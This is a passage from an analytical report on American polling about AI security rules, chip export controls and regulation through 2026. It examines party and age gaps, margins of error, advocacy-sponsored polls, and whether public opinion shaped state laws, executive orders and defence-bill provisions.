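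| Swartz, Change Research, April 2026 | China may take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard, Politico, September 2026 | The country may fall behind | Split |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% for independent standards, 9% against |

Politico and Quinnipiac probably got different results because they asked people to accept different things. A person can rank safety above competition while expecting the country to have both. Politico's respondents had to say whether a particular loss was acceptable, and some people who put safety first would presumably say it wasn't.

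Change Research also mentioned the possibility of losing the lead, so that possibility cannot explain why it found a majority and Politico did not. Its majority may have been narrow. Stricter rules are also a milder step than slowing down, since a company might follow the rules and still keep pace. And by September, the president and parts of the industry disagreed publicly about slowing down. The Associated Press story on the October poll reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models had called for a slowdown and that Trump had opposed one because China might gain an advantage. Some of his supporters may have taken their answer from him, as partisans did when the Washington Post asked about a law that did not exist.

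How hard a tradeoff these questions pose also depends on who people think is ahead. In Pew's June survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them equal and 33% were not sure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead sees no American lead to lose. That person might dismiss the warning in Change Research's question, or might want American companies to go faster to catch up.

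### Reminding people about China

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, measured the effect of the China argument by asking the same question before and after presenting it. The Republican polling firm McLaughlin & Associates interviewed 2,000 registered voters online for the project on May 11–14, 2024, together with Gingrich360, former House speaker Newt Gingrich's company. The project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) lists the questions in the order respondents apparently saw them.

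Voters first said whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development". They then read that if the United States slowed down, China and its ruling Communist Party could take the lead in AI, and said whether a Chinese lead or rapid development at home was the greater risk to Americans' safety. More chose a Chinese lead (43%) than rapid development at home (36%), and 22% didn't know. After a question about whether they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an international agreement limiting AI, they answered the first question again.

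| Preferred policy | Before the questions about China | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Put limits on its development | 66% | 50% |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% |

Support for fast development rose by 14 points. The project reports that 14% of Americans changed their opinion, but 14 points is the net change. Support for limits fell by 16 points, so at least 16% of respondents must have given a different answer the second time. A shift this large among 2,000 people who answered twice cannot be explained by chance.

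The rise probably overstates the effect the China argument would have in a real debate, because respondents read nothing in favour of limits between the two questions. Repeating a question a few minutes later, with "Now" at the start, also hints that the answer should change. But a voter who hears the argument from politicians for months may take it more seriously than someone who reads one sentence in a survey. The project did not interview the same people again, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

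Limits still led by 17 points after the questions about China. America's New Majority Project, which sponsored the poll and had an interest in the opposite result, acknowledges in its summary that rapid development remains a minority position, though it advises that the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions."

An international agreement would ease the conflict between caution and keeping the US lead over China, because both countries would have to slow down. But in the 2024 poll, 74% of voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with one, 14% had some trust and 4% had a great deal.

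That distrust does not seem to stop people from supporting agreements. In its 2025 survey, the Program for Public Consultation asked about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents read arguments for and against the treaty, including the argument that enemies who used such weapons could gain an advantage if the United States and its allies limited themselves. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, while 74% to 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 74% supported the treaty.

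Support for the treaty fell from 81% in 2024, while support for testing AI programs at home hardly changed over the same period. Growing worry about rivals could explain the drop, since the argument about enemies applies to the treaty but not to domestic tests. News of drones in the war in Ukraine could also explain it, because many people have seen how such weapons might help a country that has them.

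## Do parties and generations disagree?

Democrats and Republicans support security requirements for AI developers about equally. Republicans are more willing to restrict exports, by about 10 points or more in most polls, but at least half of Democrats also favour the restrictions. On chips, voters differ more by age than by party. In June 2026, people aged 65 and over were 25 to 33 points more likely than people under 35 to support three chip bills.

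### When a gap between parties counts

The results for one party have a larger margin of error than those for the whole sample. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats, 339 Republicans and 305 independents among the 1,007 likely voters it polled on June 10–11. Because a margin grows with the square root of the cut in sample size, the margin for a party of about 350 people is

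4.2 × √(1,007 ÷ 350) ≈ 7.1 points.

In that poll, 65% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans supported the security requirement. Each party's result has a margin of error of about 7.1 points, so the gap between them has a margin of 7.1 × √2 ≈ 10 points. Comparing the 6-point gap with the poll's published margin of 4.2 points would wrongly suggest that the parties differed. AIPI would have had to interview nearly 3,000 people for a 6-point gap to be statistically significant.

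The party margins published by AP-NORC (2026) can be used to test the assumption that weighting reduces precision as much for each party as for the whole sample. Its May 2026 poll of 1,117 adults had a margin of error of 3.8 points overall, 5.8 for the 486 Democrats and 5.9 for the 412 Republicans. Under that assumption, scaling the overall margin by sample size gives 5.8 and 6.3, which is close enough for this purpose.

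### Security requirements and export controls

The last column of the table shows how large a gap between Democrats and Republicans chance alone could plausibly produce. Where the pollster did not report how many Democrats and Republicans it surveyed, the calculation uses a third of the sample for each party. "At least" marks polls where the calculation leaves out the effect of weighting.

| Policy and poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Republicans minus Democrats | Gap chance could produce |
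|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity standards, AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 68% | 70% | 66% | −2 | 9 |
| Same policy, arguments on both sides, January 2025 | 64% | 65% | 64% | 0 | 9 |
| Security requirement, AIPI, June 2026 | 65% | 74% | 71% | +6 | 10 |
| Ban on exporting powerful models, AIPI, May, probably 2024 | 60% | 58% | 76% | +16 | 12 |
| Same ban, TIME, June 2024 | 59% | Not given | 73% | +14 | At least 7 |
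| Same ban, AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 62% | 59% | 66% | +4 | 9 |
| Limits on sharing AI software and hardware, AIPI, June 2026 | 61% | 59% | 72% | +11 | 10 |
| Ban on all AI chip sales to China, American Compass, May 2026 | 50% | 55% | 67% | +17 | At least 8 |
| Chip Security Act, June 18, 2026 | 57% | 54% | 68% | +11 | 9 |
| MATCH Act, June 18, 2026 | 59% | 50% | 77% | +18 | 9 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, June 18, 2026 | 63% | 61% | 72% | +9 | 9 |

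Chance could explain all of the partisan gaps on security requirements. Most of the gaps on export controls are larger than chance could produce, though several only barely. Republicans were more supportive in all six samples that pollsters asked about export controls, which would happen only once in 64 tries if the parties held the same views. Five of the samples came from AIPI, whose panels might share a flaw, but YouGov's poll for American Compass found one of the widest gaps.

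The figures on the three bills come from the AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026). The widest split was over the MATCH Act, which would hold companies in allied countries to American rules on chipmaking equipment. Republicans were 18 points above Democrats, a gap about twice what chance could explain. Independents were 27 points below Republicans, partly because 30% of independents were unsure, compared with 16% of Republicans. Independents were also 9 points below Democrats, but that difference is within the margin of error.

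In announcing these results, AIPI correctly stressed that majorities of both parties backed the bills. American Compass claimed that a majority in every party wanted a complete chip ban, but its own chart shows 50% support among Democrats.

### A warning from AIPI's May poll

Republicans were far more worried about AI than Democrats in AIPI's May survey, probably from 2024. Among Republicans, 76% said that stopping or significantly slowing AI progress would be a good thing, compared with 43% of Democrats, and 71% said they felt afraid of AI, compared with 46% of Democrats.

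A 33-point gap is nearly three times what chance could produce in that poll, so a reader who checked only the margin of error would accept it. Other polls don't support it. If the year is 2024, America's New Majority Project was interviewing 2,000 voters about a week later, and 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred limits on AI development. AIPI's own question on excitement and concern also gave unstable party results:

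| Somewhat or mostly concerned about AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| May, probably 2024 | 53% | 73% |
| January 2025 | 48% | 53% |
| June 2026 | 61% | 52% |

Opinion may have changed, but the May sample probably contained an unusual set of Republicans. AIPI weighted it by education, gender, race, survey engagement and 2020 vote, but not by age, which it added in later polls. The whole poll was about as precise as a random sample of 400 people, so a third of it was about as precise as a random sample of 130. In a subgroup that small, a few people with large weights can shift the result by several points, and the margin of error does not show whether the panel itself was unrepresentative.

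A smaller real gap may have existed at the time. The title of Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* implies that the parties had once differed. The same caution applies to the May results on exports, particularly the finding that 76% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing. No later poll has measured that gap.

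### Younger people are less hawkish on chips

In American Compass's survey, 72% of the Silent Generation (born by 1945), 69% of baby boomers and 65% of Generation X supported a complete ban on selling AI chips to China, but only 45% of Millennials and 39% of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2006) did.

The survey included only 122 members of Generation Z, for a margin of error of at least 9 points (0.98 ÷ √122), and 43 members of the Silent Generation, for a margin of at least 15. The 6-point difference between Generation Z and Millennials could easily be due to chance. The 20-point drop between Generation X (251 people) and Millennials (236) is more than twice the 9-point margin of error for the difference between random samples of those sizes. The evidence supports a divide between people born before and after about 1981, but not a steady decline from each generation to the next.

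Younger voters still wanted to keep the best chips from China. Among Generation Z, 12% would sell China the best chips and 49% would sell older ones. Among Millennials, the figures were 15% and 40%. Younger voters also saw China differently from older voters. Among Generation Z, 82% thought that 25 years of free trade with China had been good for the United States on balance, and 68% wanted to encourage Chinese companies to build factories there. People with those views have less reason to want a total ban on chip sales to China.

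AI Policy Institute found a similar pattern a month later, in a poll with more young people in it (336 respondents under 35).

| AIPI, June 18, 2026 | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the Chip Security Act | 43% | 56% | 61% | 76% |
| Support the MATCH Act | 48% | 60% | 63% | 76% |
| Support the AI OVERWATCH Act | 52% | 66% | 64% | 77% |
| Put restricting chip sales for national security ahead of helping US companies sell | 43% | 64% | 65% | 76% |

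The gaps between the youngest and oldest groups in the table are far larger than the roughly 12 points that chance could produce. On the last question, people under 35 were almost evenly divided, with 41% choosing to help American companies sell more technology.

Younger voters are more often Democrats, but that explains little of the age gap in support for the Chip Security Act. In this poll, 42% of people under 35 were Democrats and 23% Republicans, compared with 34% and 45% of those aged 65 and over. If people of every age had held their party's average view, support for the act would have been about 58% among the young and 61% among the old, a gap of 3 points. The actual gap was 33 points.

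A single survey can't show whether people hold these views because of their generation or their age. Older Americans remember the Cold War, and may always have been wary of selling technology to a Communist government. Or today's young voters may become warier as they age. Only surveys repeated over many years could distinguish between the two explanations.

In AIPI's poll, support for the MATCH Act was also weaker among people who had not voted for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. Only 32% of them supported it and 46% were unsure, while 75% of Trump voters and 56% of Harris voters supported it. This group made up about a quarter of the people AIPI interviewed, and most of them had not voted at all. AIPI weighted the group down to about 7% of the result because it was estimating the views of likely voters. Non-voters are far more common among all adults, so a poll of all adults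 would probably find less support and more indecision.

### Competing with China and slowing down

Republicans and older adults care more about American leadership in AI. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party, called it extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in developing AI. So did 56% of adults aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. Pew surveyed nearly 3,500 people from a randomly recruited panel, so its 20-point party gap is much more reliable than any in AIPI's polls. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, Republicans also cared more about competing with China, while most people in both parties agreed that the government should keep AI under human control.

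Democrats and Republicans may have recently moved apart on how fast AI should advance. Between May 29 and June 1, 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). By October, AP-NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. Some of this change may come from the pollsters' different panels and somewhat different questions, but Trump's opposition to a slowdown may also have influenced his supporters. In Politico's September poll, his voters were especially keen to keep the lead over China, which is consistent with this, though Goddard's summary gives no percentages by 2024 vote.

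Polls disagree about whether younger or older Americans are more concerned about the pace of AI. AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about it than people over 60, and Balara (2025) reported that voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour a careful approach. But YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 were content with the current pace, compared with 18% of older adults. This may be partly because YouGov's younger group included people in their thirties and early forties, who may feel differently from students and new graduates.

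Republicans are more interested in the race, but most still support regulation. Gallup found in 2025 that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. The parties disagree more about international cooperation. In a 2026 Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

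Some party gaps also seem to depend on who is in office. In January 2025, 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans wanted Congress to pass a law making the US AI Safety Institute permanent, Transformer reported. The government set up the institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When AIPI asked about the renamed office in June 2026, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans wanted it made permanent. The 18-point rise among Republicans is about twice what chance could produce. But AIPI had also reworded the question to emphasize cyberattacks and American leadership more, so the change of president may explain only part of the rise.

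Attitudes to AI companies, by contrast, have become more partisan. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Security requirements apply to these companies, so Republicans who come to like the companies might become less willing to regulate them. AIPI's June 2026 result shows no sign of that yet.

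### A poll of Republicans only

Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) on May 8–10, 2026. Of these, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced AI systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards at all.

The main advantage of interviewing only Republicans is precision. The margin of error was 4 points, compared with about 7 for the Republicans in AIPI's polls, so the sample is large enough to show that most Republicans chose mandatory testing when asked this question. It can't show whether they differ from Democrats, who weren't interviewed. Comparing the 71% with a figure for Democrats from another survey would mix the effect of party with differences in wording and date. The sample also left out independents who lean Republican, whom Pew and AP-NORC count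 as Republicans.

Earlier parts of the questionnaire probably raised the 71% figure. Respondents had already read that Trump was considering a plan to test AI systems before release, and that he had called for safeguards in an interview. In AIPI's June poll, 81% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance, so his apparent endorsement would influence them. Respondents had also just chosen between a quotation from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about keeping things safe and one from David Sacks about letting the private sector "cook".

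Morning Consult's testing question had no "not sure" option, which 17% had chosen on the preceding question. If the same share were unsure about testing but answered in the same proportions as everyone else, offering that option would lower support from 71% to about 59% (0.83 × 71%). That is close to the 62% of Republicans who preferred required review to voluntary review in AIPI's June poll.

ARI had a reason to poll only Republicans, since a Republican administration would care more about its own voters' views than about a national average. Rocco announced the results for ARI in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* while the White House was considering an executive order on AI oversight. ARI had written to the White House that week to recommend mandatory testing. The poll questions presented a policy that Trump already seemed to favour, so the result is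 good evidence that Republicans would accept mandatory testing with his backing, but it doesn't show how many would still want it if he opposed it.

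## Has public support changed the law?

Congress has not passed a security requirement for AI developers, although 64% to 70% of AIPI's respondents have favoured one since January 2025. Export controls have come further. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence act, a year after leaving out a similar one. Public support for both policies barely changed in that time, so it can't explain on its own why Congress acted on chips but not on developers' security.

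| Measure | Closest poll result | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | 59% to 65% support in AIPI's three polls, 28% in the California Chamber's | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Later state laws on advanced AI | 73% of Californians for mandatory testing and cybersecurity (AIPI, July 2024) | California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027 |
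| Federal ban on state AI laws | 67% concerned that state bills would make it harder to beat China (TechNet, November 2025) | Congress refused it twice in 2025 |
| Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | 33% for selling only older chips, 58% for selling none (American Compass, May 2026) | The government grants licences, but Nvidia has stopped selling |
| Chip Security, MATCH and AI OVERWATCH Acts | 60% to 66% support (AIPI, June 2026) | Leaders have agreed to attach them to the defence act, which Congress has not passed |
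| Government vetting of new models | 82% support (Institute for Family Studies, May 2026) | President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 makes it voluntary |
| White House accord | Three in four support it (AIPI) | Six companies signed it on September 29, 2026, and it is not a law |

### How polls reach lawmakers

Advocates publish polls when a decision is near. AIPI, which says it aims in part to "pressure lawmakers to take action", polled Californians on SB 1047 in July, August and September 2024, as the bill went through the legislature and then to the governor. In June 2026 it released its poll on the three chip bills while Congress was considering them. Its director, Daniel Colson, told the press that voters "consistently place security first" when pollsters ask them to weigh security against commercial innovation.

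In the week of its poll of Republicans, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the White House asking for mandatory testing, federal contracts conditional on passing a security review, and a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. Rocco reports that 89% of the Republicans polled agreed with Trump's recent remarks that advanced AI needs some safeguards. That figure would have reassured a White House weighing its own order, but agreeing that AI needs some safeguards is much weaker than endorsing ARI's proposals.

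Industry groups use polls in the same way. The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned its poll on SB 1047, with the one-sided question, in the weeks before the legislature's final vote. TechNet polled voters about state AI laws in late November 2025, when Congress was deciding whether to ban such laws in that year's defence act. In that poll, 67% were concerned about competing with China, which supported the case for the ban that TechNet's members wanted. Two weeks later negotiators left the ban out of the act, so industry polls don't reliably change the law either.

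One set of polling numbers on SB 1047 showed 28% support and another showed 59%, so a legislator who saw both could have cited whichever suited their planned vote. Competing polls may well cancel each other out, leaving lawmakers to rely on their own sense of what voters care about.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom argued that the bill targeted models by size and cost, even though smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. He did not cite public opinion as a reason for the veto.

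Earlier that month he had said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers. About two weeks before the veto, AIPI had asked California voters about a version of that concern. More of them were concerned about bad actors using AI (54%) than about power concentrating in large technology companies and their closed models (31%). But voters were more favourable to the bill than to their state going first. If Congress did nothing, only 47% thought California should take the lead in regulating AI, while 34% wanted to leave it to the federal government.

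A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable precautions against unauthorised access, including by highly capable attackers. SB 53 instead makes the largest developers publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models and follow what they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could probably comply with a modest plan. Even so, the law comes closer to a security requirement than anything Congress has passed.

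SB 53 dropped most of the liability that companies had fought in SB 1047, but there is no sign that Californians' views changed between the two bills. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047. The earlier majorities may have encouraged Wiener to try again, but the final text looks more like a settlement with the industry and the governor than a response to polling.

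New York followed with the RAISE Act. Its sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, first wrote a stricter version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Trump and some Republican leaders in Congress wanted to stop states from passing such laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a tax bill. MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports that bipartisan resistance also kept the ban out of the defence act in December. Trump then signed an executive order. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to link some federal broadband money to states' AI rules. Trump argued that developers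 could not be expected to get approval from 50 different states.

### Chip sales and the defence act

In December 2025, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers serve customers at home before selling to China. According to Eastland, Nvidia had led the lobbying against it with the White House's support. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's Republican sponsor, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The same week, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. He said the sales would support American jobs, and the government was to take a quarter of the revenue.

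No known poll asked about the H200 decision when he made it. The closest, from American Compass, came five months later.

The next set of chip bills did much better. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). American Compass and AIPI polled on chips four and five months after that vote, so neither poll can have caused it. Committee members might have seen the earlier polls on AI model exports, but those did not mention chips.

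The bills' sponsors pressed hardest in November, during the scandal over Nvidia's compliance with export rules and alleged Chinese espionage aimed at its chief executive. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) quotes several of them. Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, pointed to the scandal in a joint statement. Senator Pete Ricketts, who sponsored the MATCH Act, cited Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. None of the quoted lawmakers mentioned a poll, but politicians seldom admit to following polls, so this is weak evidence that public opinion had no influence.

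The administration had also changed its position. In 2025 it helped Nvidia defeat the GAIN AI Act. In November 2026, the White House added provisions on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act, and officials gave technical advice on the MATCH Act without endorsing it.

Accounts differ on how far the bills had got that month. The Korea Times reported on November 11 that the Senate's version of the defence act already contained all three, but on November 23 Kasanmascheff described a chip export ban as still a proposed amendment. In early December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to go into the final package, anonymous sources told Eastland.

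By then the bills went further than AIPI's one-sentence descriptions had:

| Bill | What AIPI told voters in June | What Eastland reports in December |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports | Block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| MATCH Act | Require companies in allied countries to follow American rules on equipment sales | Negotiate with allies first, then impose the controls on their companies |
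| Chip Security Act | Require exporters to add checks and report suspected diversion | Require a location tracker or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |

Blackwell chips were already off limits to China, and Trump has repeatedly said that they should be. The part of the AI OVERWATCH Act that covers these chips would therefore turn his current policy into law and stop him from reversing it for a year and a half. AIPI's respondents may well approve of this, but they had not considered it.

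Support for restricting AI exports was about 64% in both 2024 and June 2026. Over the same period the government loosened its controls on chips, then tightened them with the November rule on foreign data centres, and Congress went from dropping one chip bill to accepting three. Because support didn't change, it can't explain those shifts. The scandal, the administration's new position and the coming change of control in Congress are more likely explanations. Public support may have mattered as a background condition, since few members would back a trade restriction that most of their voters disliked.

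### The order on vetting models and the accord

The order on vetting became weaker as officials revised it. An early draft would reportedly have made vetting mandatory (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). By May the draft made vetting voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Trump cancelled the signing that month and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (CBN, *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*). The version he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days.

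AI companies helped shape the executive order. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) cites sources at AI companies who said many of them preferred a shorter review. The major companies also worked on the order with the White House. The final text states that nothing in the voluntary scheme authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, which alarmed officials.

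The order provides the vetting that the Institute for Family Studies had found popular, but without the legal requirement that most Republicans in ARI's poll had wanted. AIPI asked about required and voluntary review roughly a week after the signing, too late to affect the order. Successive drafts moved steadily away from what ARI and its respondents wanted, which suggests that polls did not shape the result.

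The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also relies on goodwill. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump on September 29. The president called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way of testing.

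The accord does little to advance a security requirement. In the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signers promise to monitor their models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and to stop the models from hacking other systems. The quoted passages do not mention theft of the models. The signers do acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

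In a Quinnipiac poll completed the weekend before the signing, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards. The accord brings in independent evaluators, which may be why AIPI later found it so popular, but companies don't have to keep their promises. The most detailed binding proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a revised outline of it on November 19. According to Kasanmascheff, it would require developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI in three years to admit independent assessors, and the Commerce Department could order them to fix persistent problems.

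### What research says about opinion and policy

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) gave an optimistic account of the public's influence on policy. They collected 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which American opinion on a policy had shifted, and checked what the government did next. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. The match was closer when the shift in opinion was large or the issue was prominent. But this method only works where opinion has shifted, and opinion on AI security and exports has hardly moved.

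Later researchers measured how often policy matched majority opinion, whether or not that opinion had changed. Alan Monroe (1998) found that American policy matched majority preferences on 55% of issues between 1980 and 1993, down from 63% in the preceding two decades. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) studied 39 policies across the states and found a match only about half the time, though more often when an issue was prominent.

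Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each happened within four years. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. By that standard, it is not unusual that there was still no federal security requirement two and a half years after AIPI first found majority support for one. Gilens and Page also estimated that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted.

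That last claim drew strong criticism. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) pointed out that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the same proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent side won only slightly more often, 53% of the time to 47%. Peter Enns (2015) argued that people without influence can still get much of what they want if their preferences overlap with those of someone who has it. This overlap also makes it hard to credit the public with a policy. On chips, most voters, many security officials and both parties' leaders now want similar things, so the outcome would look the same whichever of them had driven it.

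Randomised experiments can show whether public opinion influences legislators or just matches views they already hold. During a special session of New Mexico's legislature in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 residents about the governor's proposed tax rebate and sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the state's House members. Receiving the results led those members to vote more in line with their constituents than the others did. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered officials data on local opinion, few looked at it, and those with access understood their voters no better.

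No known experiment has done this with an AI poll. AIPI came closest to collecting the data needed in January 2026, when it polled ten competitive House districts, but it averaged only about 280 respondents in each. Most of its polls are national, so members of Congress can learn little from them about their own constituents.

### How much did AI matter in the 2026 elections?

According to the research, salience (how much an issue matters to voters compared with others) plays a large role in whether public support changes the law. AIPI acknowledged in 2024 that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics". By the November 2026 midterm elections, AI was much more prominent, but estimates of its importance to voters depended heavily on the poll question.

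| Poll | What it asked voters about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Whether AI and data centres were the most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% |
| Gallup, October | How important each of 11 issues was to their vote | AI tenth |
| Pew Research Center, published October | Whether AI was "very important" to their vote | 44% |
| Exit polls in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 55%, 57% and 53% |
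| Quinnipiac, September | Whether they would be more likely to back a candidate who wants stricter guardrails | Nearly 75% |

The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports the New York Times/Siena result, the Gallup ranking and the state exit polls, and concludes that AI "was not a defining issue for many voters". Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes much AI regulation, so the conclusion fits its position, but other pollsters' results mostly agree. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, and 84% called the economy very important.

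UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that climate change came last, with 29% calling it extremely important, while about 40% said so of immigration. Only climate change ranked below AI, so Gallup's figure for AI must lie between 29% and about 40%.

Questions about "major factors" let voters name as many as they like. Roughly nine in ten national voters called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many named government corruption, according to CBS News (2026), so 55% for AI is less impressive than it sounds. Quinnipiac's question is an even weaker measure of how much the issue matters to voters, because it described a candidate by a single position. A voter could prefer the guardrails but choose a candidate for other reasons. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) quotes Quinnipiac's Tim Malloy describing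 the alternative as someone "more go, go, go".

Much of the concern was also about data centres, which use land and electricity near voters' homes, rather than theft or China. In Pew's survey 61% disliked leaders who supported building them locally, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found majorities against a local data centre in every Senate battleground. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. A candidate who responds to this opposition may have no view on export licences.

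AI was very important to 54% of voters backing Democrats and 34% of those backing Republicans, although Republicans are more supportive of export controls to keep AI from China. No known exit poll or later survey asked whether security rules or export controls had affected anyone's vote.

Public First, which favours stricter AI regulation, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and its rival Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races undecided. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Both groups largely stayed out of the general elections, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler,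 2026), so the November results are weak evidence of how voters responded to either message.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and some of them treat the result as a mandate to act against technology companies. Voters named the economy as their top issue, followed by the state of democracy, and Trump's approval stood at 38% in early exit polls. Those facts would explain a Democratic victory even if AI had no effect on the vote. The result can still change policy if the winners believe AI contributed to it.

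### Lobbying, and a president opposed to binding rules

Campaign spending has had mixed results. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, in a congressional primary. He lost, even though Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect and supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

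The industry is also divided. Anthropic gave about half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, while Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to election filings cited in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

Lobbying works best at blocking bills, because opponents have several chances to stop one. A federal bill must pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate, and then get the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Supporters of the chip bills avoided some of these obstacles by attaching them to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year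 for half a century. When Trump vetoed that act in December 2020, Congress overrode the veto within days.

Trump's preference for voluntary arrangements over legal duties explains much of federal policy since 2025. But it doesn't explain why California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 while Joe Biden was president. Newsom's and Trump's objections both reflected a desire to protect the AI industry's lead.

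### What a campaign does to a large majority

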